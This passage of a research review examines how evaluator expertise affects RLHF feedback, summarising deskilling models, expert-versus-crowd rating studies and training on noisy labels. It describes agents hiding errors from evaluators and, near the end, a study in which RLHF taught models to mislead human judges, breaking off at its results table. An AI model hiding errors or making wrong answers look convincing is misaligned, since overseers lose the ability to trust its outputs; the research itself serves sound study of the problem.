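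Lang and colleagues prove that a developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believed could use the comparisons to work out how much the evaluator values each course of events, up to a constant. The exception is where the evaluator's beliefs do not distinguish between different events. In the error-hiding example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so even unlimited comparisons would give only an average value for the two cases. Where there is no such ambiguity, a slightly wrong guess about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a slight error in the result. In four simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

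The evaluator in this model lacks access to information, not expertise. However, the theorem allows any beliefs, including false ones, so it should also apply to someone who reads every word of an answer but cannot interpret it. To a person who knows no pharmacology, a weekly dose and a daily dose look equally plausible. A developer can address missing access by showing the evaluator the full log, but an evaluator who cannot interpret what they read needs training or help.

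### Expertise as a stock that practice renews

The calculations so far assume that evaluators' skill stays fixed. In a guest article for VentureBeat (2026), Ahmad Al-Dahle, the chief technology officer of Airbnb, makes the popular argument that it will decline. He argues that AI now does the document review, first-pass research and code review on which beginners used to learn, so fewer people will develop the judgement that evaluators need. Each company is making a sensible saving, and none intends this result. Al-Dahle accepts that AI learned to play Go at a superhuman level without human judges, but he notes that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas laws change and doctors may not learn for years whether a diagnosis was right. He also worries about advanced mathematics, which is a weaker example of the evaluation problem because a computer can check a formal proof.

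Economists have put similar arguments into equations that treat expertise as a stock, which practice increases and forgetting reduces. Good psychological evidence supports the role of practice. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites Kahneman and Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is valid when a field has regularities to learn and the expert has had prolonged practice with feedback.

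Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use two versions of the idea. In the fuller one, education and practice multiply each other, so neither can fully replace the other. Simulated practice counts for less than real work if the simulation is unrealistic. The simpler version is:

change in expertise = practice at work + simulated practice − d × expertise

Here d is the fraction of expertise that people lose each year without practice. Suppose d is 10% and people spend half their time on hands-on work. Expertise then settles at 0.5/0.1, or 5 units. If AI takes over enough of the work to cut practice to a fifth of their time, expertise will fall towards 2 units, getting halfway there in about seven years. To stay at 5, people would have to spend another 30% of their time on simulated cases.

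Catalini and colleagues call the loss of beginners' work the Missing Junior Loop. Their equation has no tipping point. Expertise falls to the level that the remaining practice can support and approaches zero only if practice stops. This decline makes checking more expensive, because a second formula sets the cost of checking a task at the wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by expertise. Firms check a task only if this cost fits their budget, so when expertise falls from 5 to 2, the longest delay they can afford falls by 60%. Human checking therefore disappears first from tasks whose failures take longest to appear, such as writing software that passes every test but contains a security hole. Firms could use AI checkers instead, but Catalini and colleagues assume that these would share the blind spots of the AI they check.

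Existing experts face what the paper calls the Codifier's Curse. Whenever they correct or score an AI's output, their feedback becomes training data. In the equation, the stock of knowledge grows through research and in proportion to the hours experts spend steering and checking AI. As it grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, which removes opportunities for practice. One expert's refusal to label achieves little, because a competitor will take the fee. In these equations, labelling harms expertise only by removing practice, and developers could also use the knowledge it captures to check models.

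The assumption that the hours experts spend checking AI output do not count as practice matters a great deal for RLHF. If reviewing does help evaluators maintain their skills, which is plausible when they learn the right answer afterwards, their expertise declines more slowly. Catalini and colleagues also do not consider decline inevitable, because AI could generate realistic cases for people to practise on.

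### When general knowledge can collapse

A more dramatic outcome is possible if people choose how much effort to put into learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that need both general and specific knowledge. General knowledge, such as how methotrexate works, belongs to a whole community. Specific knowledge, such as the state of a patient's kidneys, concerns one case. The model assumes that specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. People who work on a case learn about that case and also add a little to general knowledge. They gain almost nothing personally from that addition, so they work only for the sake of the case. AI that supplies good specific advice reduces the reward for effort, so people make less effort and add less to general knowledge.

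The model has two main equations. In the first, the community's general knowledge in the next period equals its current knowledge plus what everyone's effort adds, minus what is lost as the world changes, such as when new diseases and treatments appear. In the second, people increase their effort until the burden of a little more would equal the benefit. That benefit rises with general knowledge and falls as the AI becomes more accurate.

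General knowledge can fall into a self-reinforcing collapse only if the elasticity of effort is above 4. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about 34%.

The threshold depends on how people's effort responds when general knowledge is already scarce. If knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only to half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge falls towards zero. The threshold of 4 is specific to the formulas that Acemoglu and colleagues chose for payoffs and learning.

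If the elasticity is below 4, the community always returns to a single stable level of general knowledge. More accurate AI lowers that level, which approaches zero as accuracy grows without limit. If the elasticity is above 4 and the AI is moderately accurate, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a stable level of it, while one that starts with too little eventually has none. Above a critical level of accuracy, every such community ends up with none. Better AI can therefore help people up to a point and harm them beyond it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest deliberately making the AI's advice less precise to preserve the incentive to learn. They also find that better sharing of human knowledge always helps.

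The basic model has no evaluators, and the AI's accuracy is fixed regardless of what people know. People end up unable to use the AI's good advice, but its accuracy does not fall. Even a complete collapse in this model would therefore not show that faulty feedback degrades AI.

### How sharply people cut their effort

Nobody has shown that the elasticity of effort is above 4 in any profession. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the collapse of general knowledge depends on this elasticity and that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate it. Professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties may keep people learning even when AI has answered their immediate question. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that institutions can make effort less elastic, as compulsory years of medical training would. General knowledge could therefore survive in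 medicine but collapse in a field that anyone can enter.

Kallel and El Louadi think researchers could estimate the elasticity from field data, but their version measures how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, while the threshold of 4 applies to how effort responds to the reward for effort. If a study found that effort falls by 2% for every 1% gain in accuracy, researchers could compare that 2 with the threshold only if they also knew how much the extra accuracy had reduced the reward.

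People may also spend the effort they save on something else. A pharmacist who no longer checks routine doses might study rare drug interactions and publish the results, which would add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi say that the central mechanism would fail if people did this systematically. The available evidence does not settle whether they do. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites. The drop fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis.

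Kallel and El Louadi also object to the rigid division of knowledge into two kinds, and to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption is hard to defend, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI's role in designing new proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension, where the worst outcome leaves the community with some general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi's remaining objections are that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and that no government is likely to make AI less accurate on purpose.

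Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and works for the same reward. Real communities include older experts who teach and maintain standards for the sake of their reputation or their apprentices, and who continue even when AI gives good advice. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who stay productive after childbearing age and help the young survive in every human population anthropologists have studied. In the model, such experts would keep adding to general knowledge, so it could never fall to zero.

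Under Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, even a small inflow prevents general knowledge from collapsing completely, although a community could still get stuck at a low level. If everybody else stopped learning, an inflow worth 5% of the maximum in each period would hold general knowledge at 20% of the maximum. Robbins wants senior practitioners to audit AI output as a permanent job and to take part in RLHF. But today's senior practitioners learned as juniors, and Robbins does not explain where their successors would come from.

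### Where senior experts come from

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models the supply of senior experts within a firm. It builds on an equation for a single worker's skill that Caosun and Aral published earlier in 2026. In that equation, skill gradually approaches the worker's full potential multiplied by the share of work they do unaided, so someone who delegates 60% of their work to AI ends up at 40% of their potential.

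Catrinescu models a firm with two groups of workers. Juniors do routine tasks, for which AI supplies much of the skill, and seniors do tasks that still require judgement. AI gradually covers more of the tasks. Juniors become seniors only through unaided practice on tasks that AI does not yet cover. The rate at which new seniors form is therefore proportional to the product of the number of juniors, the share of their work they do unaided, and the share of tasks AI does not cover. If the firm cuts its juniors by a fifth, the rest start delegating half their work, and the uncovered share falls from 60% to 40%, seniors will form at only about 27% of the earlier rate, although none of the three changes is extreme.

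The firm also needs fewer seniors as AI improves, so it faces a shortage only if the supply of seniors falls more than the need for them. In Catrinescu's baseline, the firm eventually needs 74% of the seniors it had before it adopted AI, but its juniors can replenish only 37%. The shortage begins in 2032, and the firm loses 1.5% of its output by 2035 and 9% by 2050. If juniors delegate everything to AI, none of them become seniors. In the model, giving juniors some of the uncovered work without AI, and accepting lower quality while they learn, brings the number of seniors to within 2% of what the firm needs.

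The dates depend on uncertain assumptions. Catrinescu has no measurement of how fast AI learns to do tasks that require judgement, and calls this rate the model's least certain parameter. The model also fixes the speed of AI adoption in advance and holds seniors' skill constant, despite some evidence that it erodes. That evidence, like the evidence of a recent fall in junior employment, comes from clinical and workplace studies. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) acknowledges that comparing heavy and light AI users at one moment cannot show that anyone's skill has declined.

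In the model, a shortage of senior staff harms the firm but not the AI it rents. Catrinescu assumes that the AI vendor's progress does not depend on any single firm, which is reasonable because one firm's experts contribute very little to a product that learns from everyone. If every firm ran short of experts at once, the vendor would also lose its source of expert feedback, but the model does not cover that case.

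### From human skill back to the AI

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model how reliance on AI can make the AI itself less capable. In their model, reliance erodes human cognitive ability, which lowers the quality of the data the AI learns from, and the poorer data makes the AI less capable. They report a critical level of reliance above which the system shifts from joint improvement to decline.

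Their equations do not support the tipping point. In the version they simulate, the researchers choose the level of reliance in advance, and at any constant level the equations are linear. Each level above zero then has exactly one equilibrium, which is stable, and more reliance lowers it smoothly. The critical level in the simulation is only where the data-quality curve bends most sharply. The AI's capability also has no effect on human ability in these equations, so the feedback loop the paper describes is incomplete.

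Wu and colleagues call the model conceptual rather than a measured description of society. Its general claim that weaker human skill leads to poorer data, and poorer data to weaker AI, is plausible. But the model uses a single number for the quality of all data, from a specialist's rating of a dose to an ordinary web page. It therefore cannot predict how much expertise evaluators would have to lose before a reward model began to favour wrong answers.

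## Experiments comparing evaluators with different expertise

The harm a polished but flawed answer can do depends on how many evaluators notice the flaw and what the others choose. Researchers can measure both by giving the same outputs to people with different expertise, asking everyone the same question, and scoring their judgements against an answer key that doesn't depend on either group's opinion. Real experiments usually meet only some of these conditions. They also compare different people at one time, so they test the second claim in the chain, that less expertise leads to worse judgements, but not whether anyone's expertise is declining. A pharmacist who is out of practice still knows much that a crowdworker never learned, so the gap between experts and novices is probably an upper limit on the damage that deskilling could do.

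### Translators and crowdworkers

Machine translation researchers faced this problem years before chatbot developers did. WMT, the field's annual competition, ranked translation systems by human ratings, some from crowdworkers. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, asked professional translators to judge entries from the 2020 competition again. They used ten German translations of the same English news, three by people and seven by machines, and ten English translations of the same Chinese news, two by people and eight by machines.

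In the most detailed evaluation, professionals could see the whole document and marked up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence. A major error normally counted for five points and a minor one for one point. The resulting ranking of the German translations had little in common with WMT's, and for Chinese to English the two rankings were negatively correlated. WMT's raters had ranked one human translation from Chinese last of nine, while the professionals ranked it second of ten.

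This contrast exaggerates the effect of expertise, because the methods differed as well. WMT's crowdworkers never saw the Chinese original and compared each translation with a human reference. Its English-to-German raters were researchers and translators, not crowdworkers. Freitag and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals rated the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. These are some of the average scores for English to German:

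| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowdworkers ranked the ten German translations much as the professionals did, with a correlation of about 0.94 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical orders. But they understated the size of the differences. They scored the best human translation 0.2 points above the best machine translation, while the professionals scored it 1.2 points above. For Chinese to English, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.3, and the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and a human translation seventh. Their ten average scores were all within 0.28 points of each other, though, so some of that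 order may be due to chance.

The professionals gave the machine translations into German 4.3 times as many penalty points as the human translations for mistranslated words and phrases, but only about twice as many for problems of fluency. A reader who judged mainly by fluency would have seen a much narrower gap, which fits the crowdworkers' scores.

The crowdworkers made a systematic error in rating the human paraphrase, an existing translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could, with synonyms and different sentence structures. The professionals recognised that it was still correct and rated it above all the machine translations. The crowdworkers rated it below two of them, which Freitag and colleagues attribute to a preference for literal translations that are easy to check. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' ratings would have steered a translation system away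 from good free translations.

The study has no standard of correctness other than professional opinion, and the professionals agreed only moderately with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports their pairwise agreement as about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese. But the two separate groups of professionals mostly ranked the systems alike, even though they used different methods.

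Freitag and colleagues argue that inexperienced raters can give a useful signal while machine translation is poor, but that noise and bias may outweigh the signal as the translations improve. This would be a case of outgrown skill, since the raters' ability could stay the same while the task became harder. By 2021, many automatic metrics already agreed more closely with the professionals' detailed scores than WMT's human ratings did.

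### Specialists against non-specialists with a search engine

Non-specialists scored well below specialists on GPQA even when they could search the web. David Rein and colleagues built this set of 448 multiple-choice questions, which specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled non-specialists answered 34% correctly, with unrestricted web access and more than 30 minutes spent on average.

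Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Assuming people guess at random whenever they don't know, the non-specialists knew the answers to about 12% of the questions and the specialists to about 53%. The question writers supplied the answer key, and the specialists' raw score rises to 74% if mistakes they later recognised are discounted.

The result applies to an unusual kind of question. A careful non-specialist with a browser could probably find out how often an arthritis patient takes methotrexate, because any drug reference lists this. GPQA excludes such questions by design. Its result is good evidence that access to information does not replace expertise on some questions, but it doesn't show how common those questions are in ordinary feedback work.

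AI models have since scored far higher than the non-specialists. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a best score of 95.45% as of September 1, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI, an evaluation company, no longer runs the test on new models because the scores no longer distinguish them.

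Artificial Analysis also reports the 65% and 34% as Diamond results, but they are for the full set. Diamond contains only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one in three non-specialists did. Comparing the models' 96% with the specialists' 65% therefore overstates the models' lead by an unknown amount. The models miss about seven of Diamond's 198 questions, and only a very good specialist could tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong on those.

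A non-specialist evaluator who asked one of these models now would probably score far above 34%, but their judgement would then rest on the same sort of system it was meant to check.

### Planted errors and errors nobody planted

GPQA measured whether people could answer questions, but evaluators have to notice when somebody else's answer is wrong. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested that more directly. Twelve raters scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons for the same videos, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by two points or more, which left 26 valid planted errors. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the changes.

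The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI scores that were about right, which gives a signal detection sensitivity of about 1.1. They did much better than guessing but still missed most of the errors. They caught 29% of the errors when the false score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They also caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%).

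Raters afterwards revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. That seems a little harsh, because someone who rejects a false AI score and trusts their own rating has no reason to change it. When raters did revise a rating after a planted error, they moved it towards the false score 17% of the time. Developers would do well to record evaluators' doubts about an AI judgement as well as their final ratings, which often don't reveal those doubts.

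This experiment is weaker evidence about domain expertise than the word "experts" suggests. The raters had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience, but the experiment had no non-expert group for comparison. The researchers also excluded any planted error that a rater could not verify from the video itself. The 44% therefore mostly reflects attention and judgement, and the rate for errors that require outside knowledge could well be lower.

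An error that nobody planted suggests as much. The narrator of a video about meiosis said that DNA replication happens in prophase I, when it happens earlier, in interphase. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, and one remarked that they did not know enough to judge. The AI caught the mistake. The raters all had teaching experience, but their agreement was not evidence that the explanation was correct, because they all lacked the same piece of biology.

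Evaluators who know a subject well can notice more. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge AI answers about their own papers. One question was how a team had tested a microphone array before using it. A specialist in language models noted that the answer lacked crucial information. The scientist who had written the paper also saw that the answer got the sequence of tests wrong, because it left out the first test, which was the main one of its kind.

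Both reviewers would presumably have marked that answer down, so their thumbs-down ratings would have been identical. The scientist's advantage was knowing what was wrong, which is the information needed to write a rubric. However, this is one example, and the experts in that phase of the study were also its authors.

Even authors miss errors in answers about their own work. In the second phase of a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, ten other scientists readily noticed wrong and incomplete answers, but a list of 20 error types appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also cite a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, in which only 28% of studies used domain experts.

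### What people judge by when they cannot judge the content

Missed flaws do the most harm when the evaluators who miss them are biased in the same direction. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked for such biases as three researchers in communication technology judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The 23 prompts covered topics ranging from health policy to bus refunds. Some of the last prompts were about events or documents that do not exist.

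The evaluators tended to reward long, formally structured answers. They often treated the number of references as a sign of credibility, whether or not they were genuine or relevant. When asked what a new UNESCO charter on AI education had changed, Gemini correctly replied that no such charter existed but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported the contradiction.

They also disagreed considerably. One evaluator gave an answer about a train journey the lowest score for relevance, another gave it the middle score, and the third gave it the highest. Their individual scores evidently varied even though they shared a preference for length and references.

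The study used three evaluators, all from the research team, so it describes this behaviour better than it measures it. The researchers did not vary an answer's length or number of references while keeping the content fixed, so they cannot say how much either mattered. They also did not compare their evaluators with specialists in health policy or transport law. The pattern supports the assumption that people who miss a flaw prefer the polished answer, but it cannot show how often they do. Oliveira and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that longer answers raised people's confidence even when they were less accurate.

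A study can have experts and laypeople rate the same answers without testing how well the laypeople find errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave five physicians and ten laypeople the same 90 chatbot answers to questions that patients had posted online. The physicians scored qualities such as medical accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice. Comparing the two sets of scores can show whether laypeople trust the answers that physicians consider accurate, but not how many errors the laypeople would have found, because nobody asked them to look for any.

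In a small experiment on feedback for RLHF, participants who scored high on a test of rationality gave more consistent feedback than the others, and their feedback was closer to that of experts. This is weak evidence about domain expertise because the test measured rationality, not knowledge of a subject.

### Physicians who know less than the AI

Specialists now often evaluate models that answer questions better than they do. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years of experience after their specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions from existing medical tests with answer keys. After each question, the physician saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether the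 sources supported that answer, and could then change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that the AI on its own was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better still by accepting everything it told them. Splitting their 736 decisions by whether the AI was right gives a less comfortable picture:

| | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
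|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

This tradeoff is good for patients, because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. For a developer who wants feedback on the AI, the cases where it was wrong (the right-hand column) matter most, and the physicians did worse on those after reading its answer. The share they answered correctly fell from about half to about a third.

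A physician could reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong option, so the 34% is not exactly an error detection rate. It may still overstate how well ordinary evaluators catch errors, because these physicians had to commit to their own answer first, whereas someone comparing two chatbot replies usually reads them before forming a view.

When physicians started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the plausible range for the second rate is about 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive sources at random, so physicians who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see support. Still, being misled by a cited guideline that seems to support the wrong treatment is much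 more reasonable than being misled by the length of an answer, and years of training do not obviously protect against it.

The study had no group of non-specialists, so it cannot show how many more of the AI's mistakes they would have accepted. The AI also ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is well behind today's best models. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be harder for a physician to spot.

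### Solving a problem and checking a solution

A specialist who scores below a model can still teach it if they have some way to check answers besides working out their own and comparing the two. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and a specialist who can solve 65% of them marks every answer that differs from their own as wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the specialist will flag about four of the model's five errors, along with about 33 of its correct answers. Only about one flag in nine will be right, and training on those flags would do more harm than good.

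In practice, questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for physicians too, so their mistakes are not independent, which makes this method worse. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were right 73% of the time on questions the AI got right, but only 52% of the time on those it got wrong.

But specialists do not have to work this way. A mathematician can find the faulty step in a proof that they could never have written, and a programmer can run a test that makes somebody else's code fail. An answer gives the checker something to work on, but it can also mislead them, as the physicians' results show. Reading a solution may therefore make a person better or worse at judging the question than they would have been alone. The effect probably depends on how much of the solution they can verify. They can easily check a dose in a drug reference, but may not be able to verify a judgement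 about which of two rare skin diseases a patient has.

A developer cannot tell from specialists' problem-solving scores how many of a model's errors they would catch. To find out, researchers could mix a current model's own wrong answers with correct ones and give them to specialists, junior staff and laypeople under the time limits of ordinary feedback work. They would need to establish the correct answers from outcomes or laboratory results, and report detection and false-alarm rates for each group. The model's own errors would be harder to catch than planted ones, particularly if its training had rewarded it for winning approval.

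## Training experiments with faulty or limited feedback

A model rewarded for winning approval may or may not learn to win it with wrong answers, so researchers test this by training models on feedback with known faults and measuring the results. These experiments test the third claim in the chain, that a model learns its evaluators' errors. Most of the faults are labels the researchers changed, or limits on what an evaluator has time to read or can see. None of the experiments below compared otherwise identical models trained on feedback from experts and from novices, so they provide little direct evidence about expertise.

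### Deliberately flipped labels

The simplest way to imitate poor feedback is to swap the winner and loser in some comparisons and train a model on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using a model of 770 million parameters, small even for 2024, that summarised Reddit posts or replied to users. They trained a larger reward model on real human preferences and treated its judgments as correct. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, and to compare the smaller model's answers after preference training with its answers before. The win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the answer from after training was judged better.

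When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Random errors should produce a curve of this shape. The trained model still won more than half of its contests with 45% of labels wrong, and training did harm only at 50%. The 30-point drop, which other papers often quote on its own, applies only when labels are already close to random. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences are wrong, a range that lies mostly where the curve is less steep.

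The researchers also tried to repair the data by dropping the comparisons about which the larger reward model was least confident. This improved the trained model when errors clustered on close calls, even though the best setting discarded more than half of the data. It did not help when the errors were purely random. A developer could not copy the method exactly, because the filter used the same reward model that defined the right answers.

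More recent methods try to identify unreliable labels during training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A comparison keeps its full weight if the model in training agrees with the label or disagrees only mildly. The weight falls as the disagreement grows, and at 0 the method reverses the label.

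Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons, some with randomly flipped labels. The table shows how often each trained model beat one trained on the unflipped labels with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO). A win rate of 50% means the flips did no net damage.

| Training method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
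| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, which corrects for a known flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

With 30% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO lost 15.5 points. Even when given the exact flip rate, rDPO recovered only about a third of that loss, and another method given the same rate did worse than no correction. Neither the reliability weights nor PLC-DPO (*PLC-DPO*, 2026), which sorts comparisons into probably correct, probably flipped and probably tied, lost any points. *CompassDPO* (2026), however, reports that in safety training every method it compared got worse as the flip rate rose from zero to 30%, though some declined much more slowly than others.

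The two successful methods may work by stopping the model from fitting any single label too closely, and probably not by finding the wrong labels. The reliability weights flagged only about 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections over flipped and unflipped labels as evenly as if it had chosen them at random, yet it did just as well. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels. Preventing such overfitting is useful, but it does not tell a developer which evaluators or subjects to worry about.

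### Why random flips are a poor stand-in for lost expertise

Flipping labels at random affects easy and hard comparisons equally often and doesn't favour polished answers over plain ones. A pharmacist who has forgotten part of the subject will still judge the easy comparisons correctly, but will make more mistakes on the hard ones and may favour whichever answer reads better. Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same error rate, but none favoured a particular kind of answer, so the finding does not extend to systematic error.

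In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) flipped some of the preference labels used for training, with the chance of a flip depending on features of the two answers, such as their length. They then tested how often an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these labels could identify the better answer in unflipped pairs. With 40% of the training labels flipped, ordinary DPO scored 65%. Three methods designed for noisy labels hardly helped, scoring between 64% and 67%. The team's own method, which learns which features go with flips, scored 79%, the same as it did with 20% flipped.

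That method had an advantage it would not have in practice, because the researchers generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the method fits, using features that overlapped with its inputs. A real developer would have to guess what misleads the evaluators. The flips also differ from a preference for long answers, because they depended on how much the two answers differed in length, not on which was longer.

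Luo and colleagues tested something closer to systematic error in a simulation with known true preferences. They tied some label flips to a feature unrelated to quality, then measured the angle between the true feature weights and the learned ones. A large angle means the method gives one feature, such as tone, too much weight relative to another, such as the correct dose. With correct labels, the angle was about 9 degrees. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, ordinary training gave about 22 degrees with random flips and 34 degrees with flips tied to the feature. The best correction reduced the 34 degrees only to 32.

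These methods also depend on most labels being right. They compare each label with the pattern in all the others, and the proof that the reliability weights work assumes that a first fit to the raw labels already points in the right direction. If most evaluators share a false belief, these methods could well treat the few correct labels as the flipped ones. Random flips at rates below 50% never create this situation. Luo and colleagues also prove that even a developer who knew the true value of both answers could not reliably tell from a single label whether it was flipped, unless one answer was much better than the other.

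Some apparent errors in feedback are differences in preference. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrefMoE*, a study of robot control, that annotators often disagree because they apply different criteria, such as smoothness and efficiency, and that a single reward model averages these incompatible criteria. Their reward model combines several specialised parts, and robots trained with it had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks. A developer who treated all such disagreement as noise would discard real preferences. This matters less for drug doses, where only one of the two answers is right.

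### Better labels from the same annotators

Researchers can also improve the feedback and measure how much the reward model improves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same annotators check three similar batches of comparisons, giving them more help with each successive batch. They then scored the resulting reward models on a set of standard tests.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
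|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Under the full procedure, annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and had an AI model run any code. They could also consult AI models on other questions but had to make the final judgement themselves.

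The unaided gain of 0.4 points may be due to chance, since reward models trained on the three batches before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 3.2 points is well outside that range. The annotators were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the help they received rather than from greater expertise. This is encouraging for developers whose evaluators lack facts that a search can supply, though GPQA's search-resistant questions show that search has limits.

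The experiment does not separate the benefit of search from that of the AI models. In another test, AI judges working alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3. When the researchers showed the AI judges similar comparisons that people had labelled, the score rose by a further 0.9 points. People therefore added something that the AI judges of the time could not, and some of that benefit extended to comparisons no person had checked.

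These scores measure how often a reward model picks the better answer, not how well a chatbot trained with it behaves. A high average can also hide a particular weakness. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series often mistakenly preferred answers with made-up content. It also favored answers with unnecessary spaces. Luo and colleagues measured win rates with a model from this series, so their results do not rule out that the winning models invented more facts.

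### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran RLHF on two models of about 7 billion parameters, without planting any errors, and then tested whether people could still tell when the models were wrong. One model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choices. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Both tasks had an answer key. Several people working without a time limit had settled the answer to each reading question, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of its official tests, 34 on average.

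For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. Because they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, they simulated an evaluator. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the simulated evaluator approved any program that passed the two easiest official tests. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human evaluators, compared with 0.63 between human evaluators.

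The researchers then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. All of them had passed a training round, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

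| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
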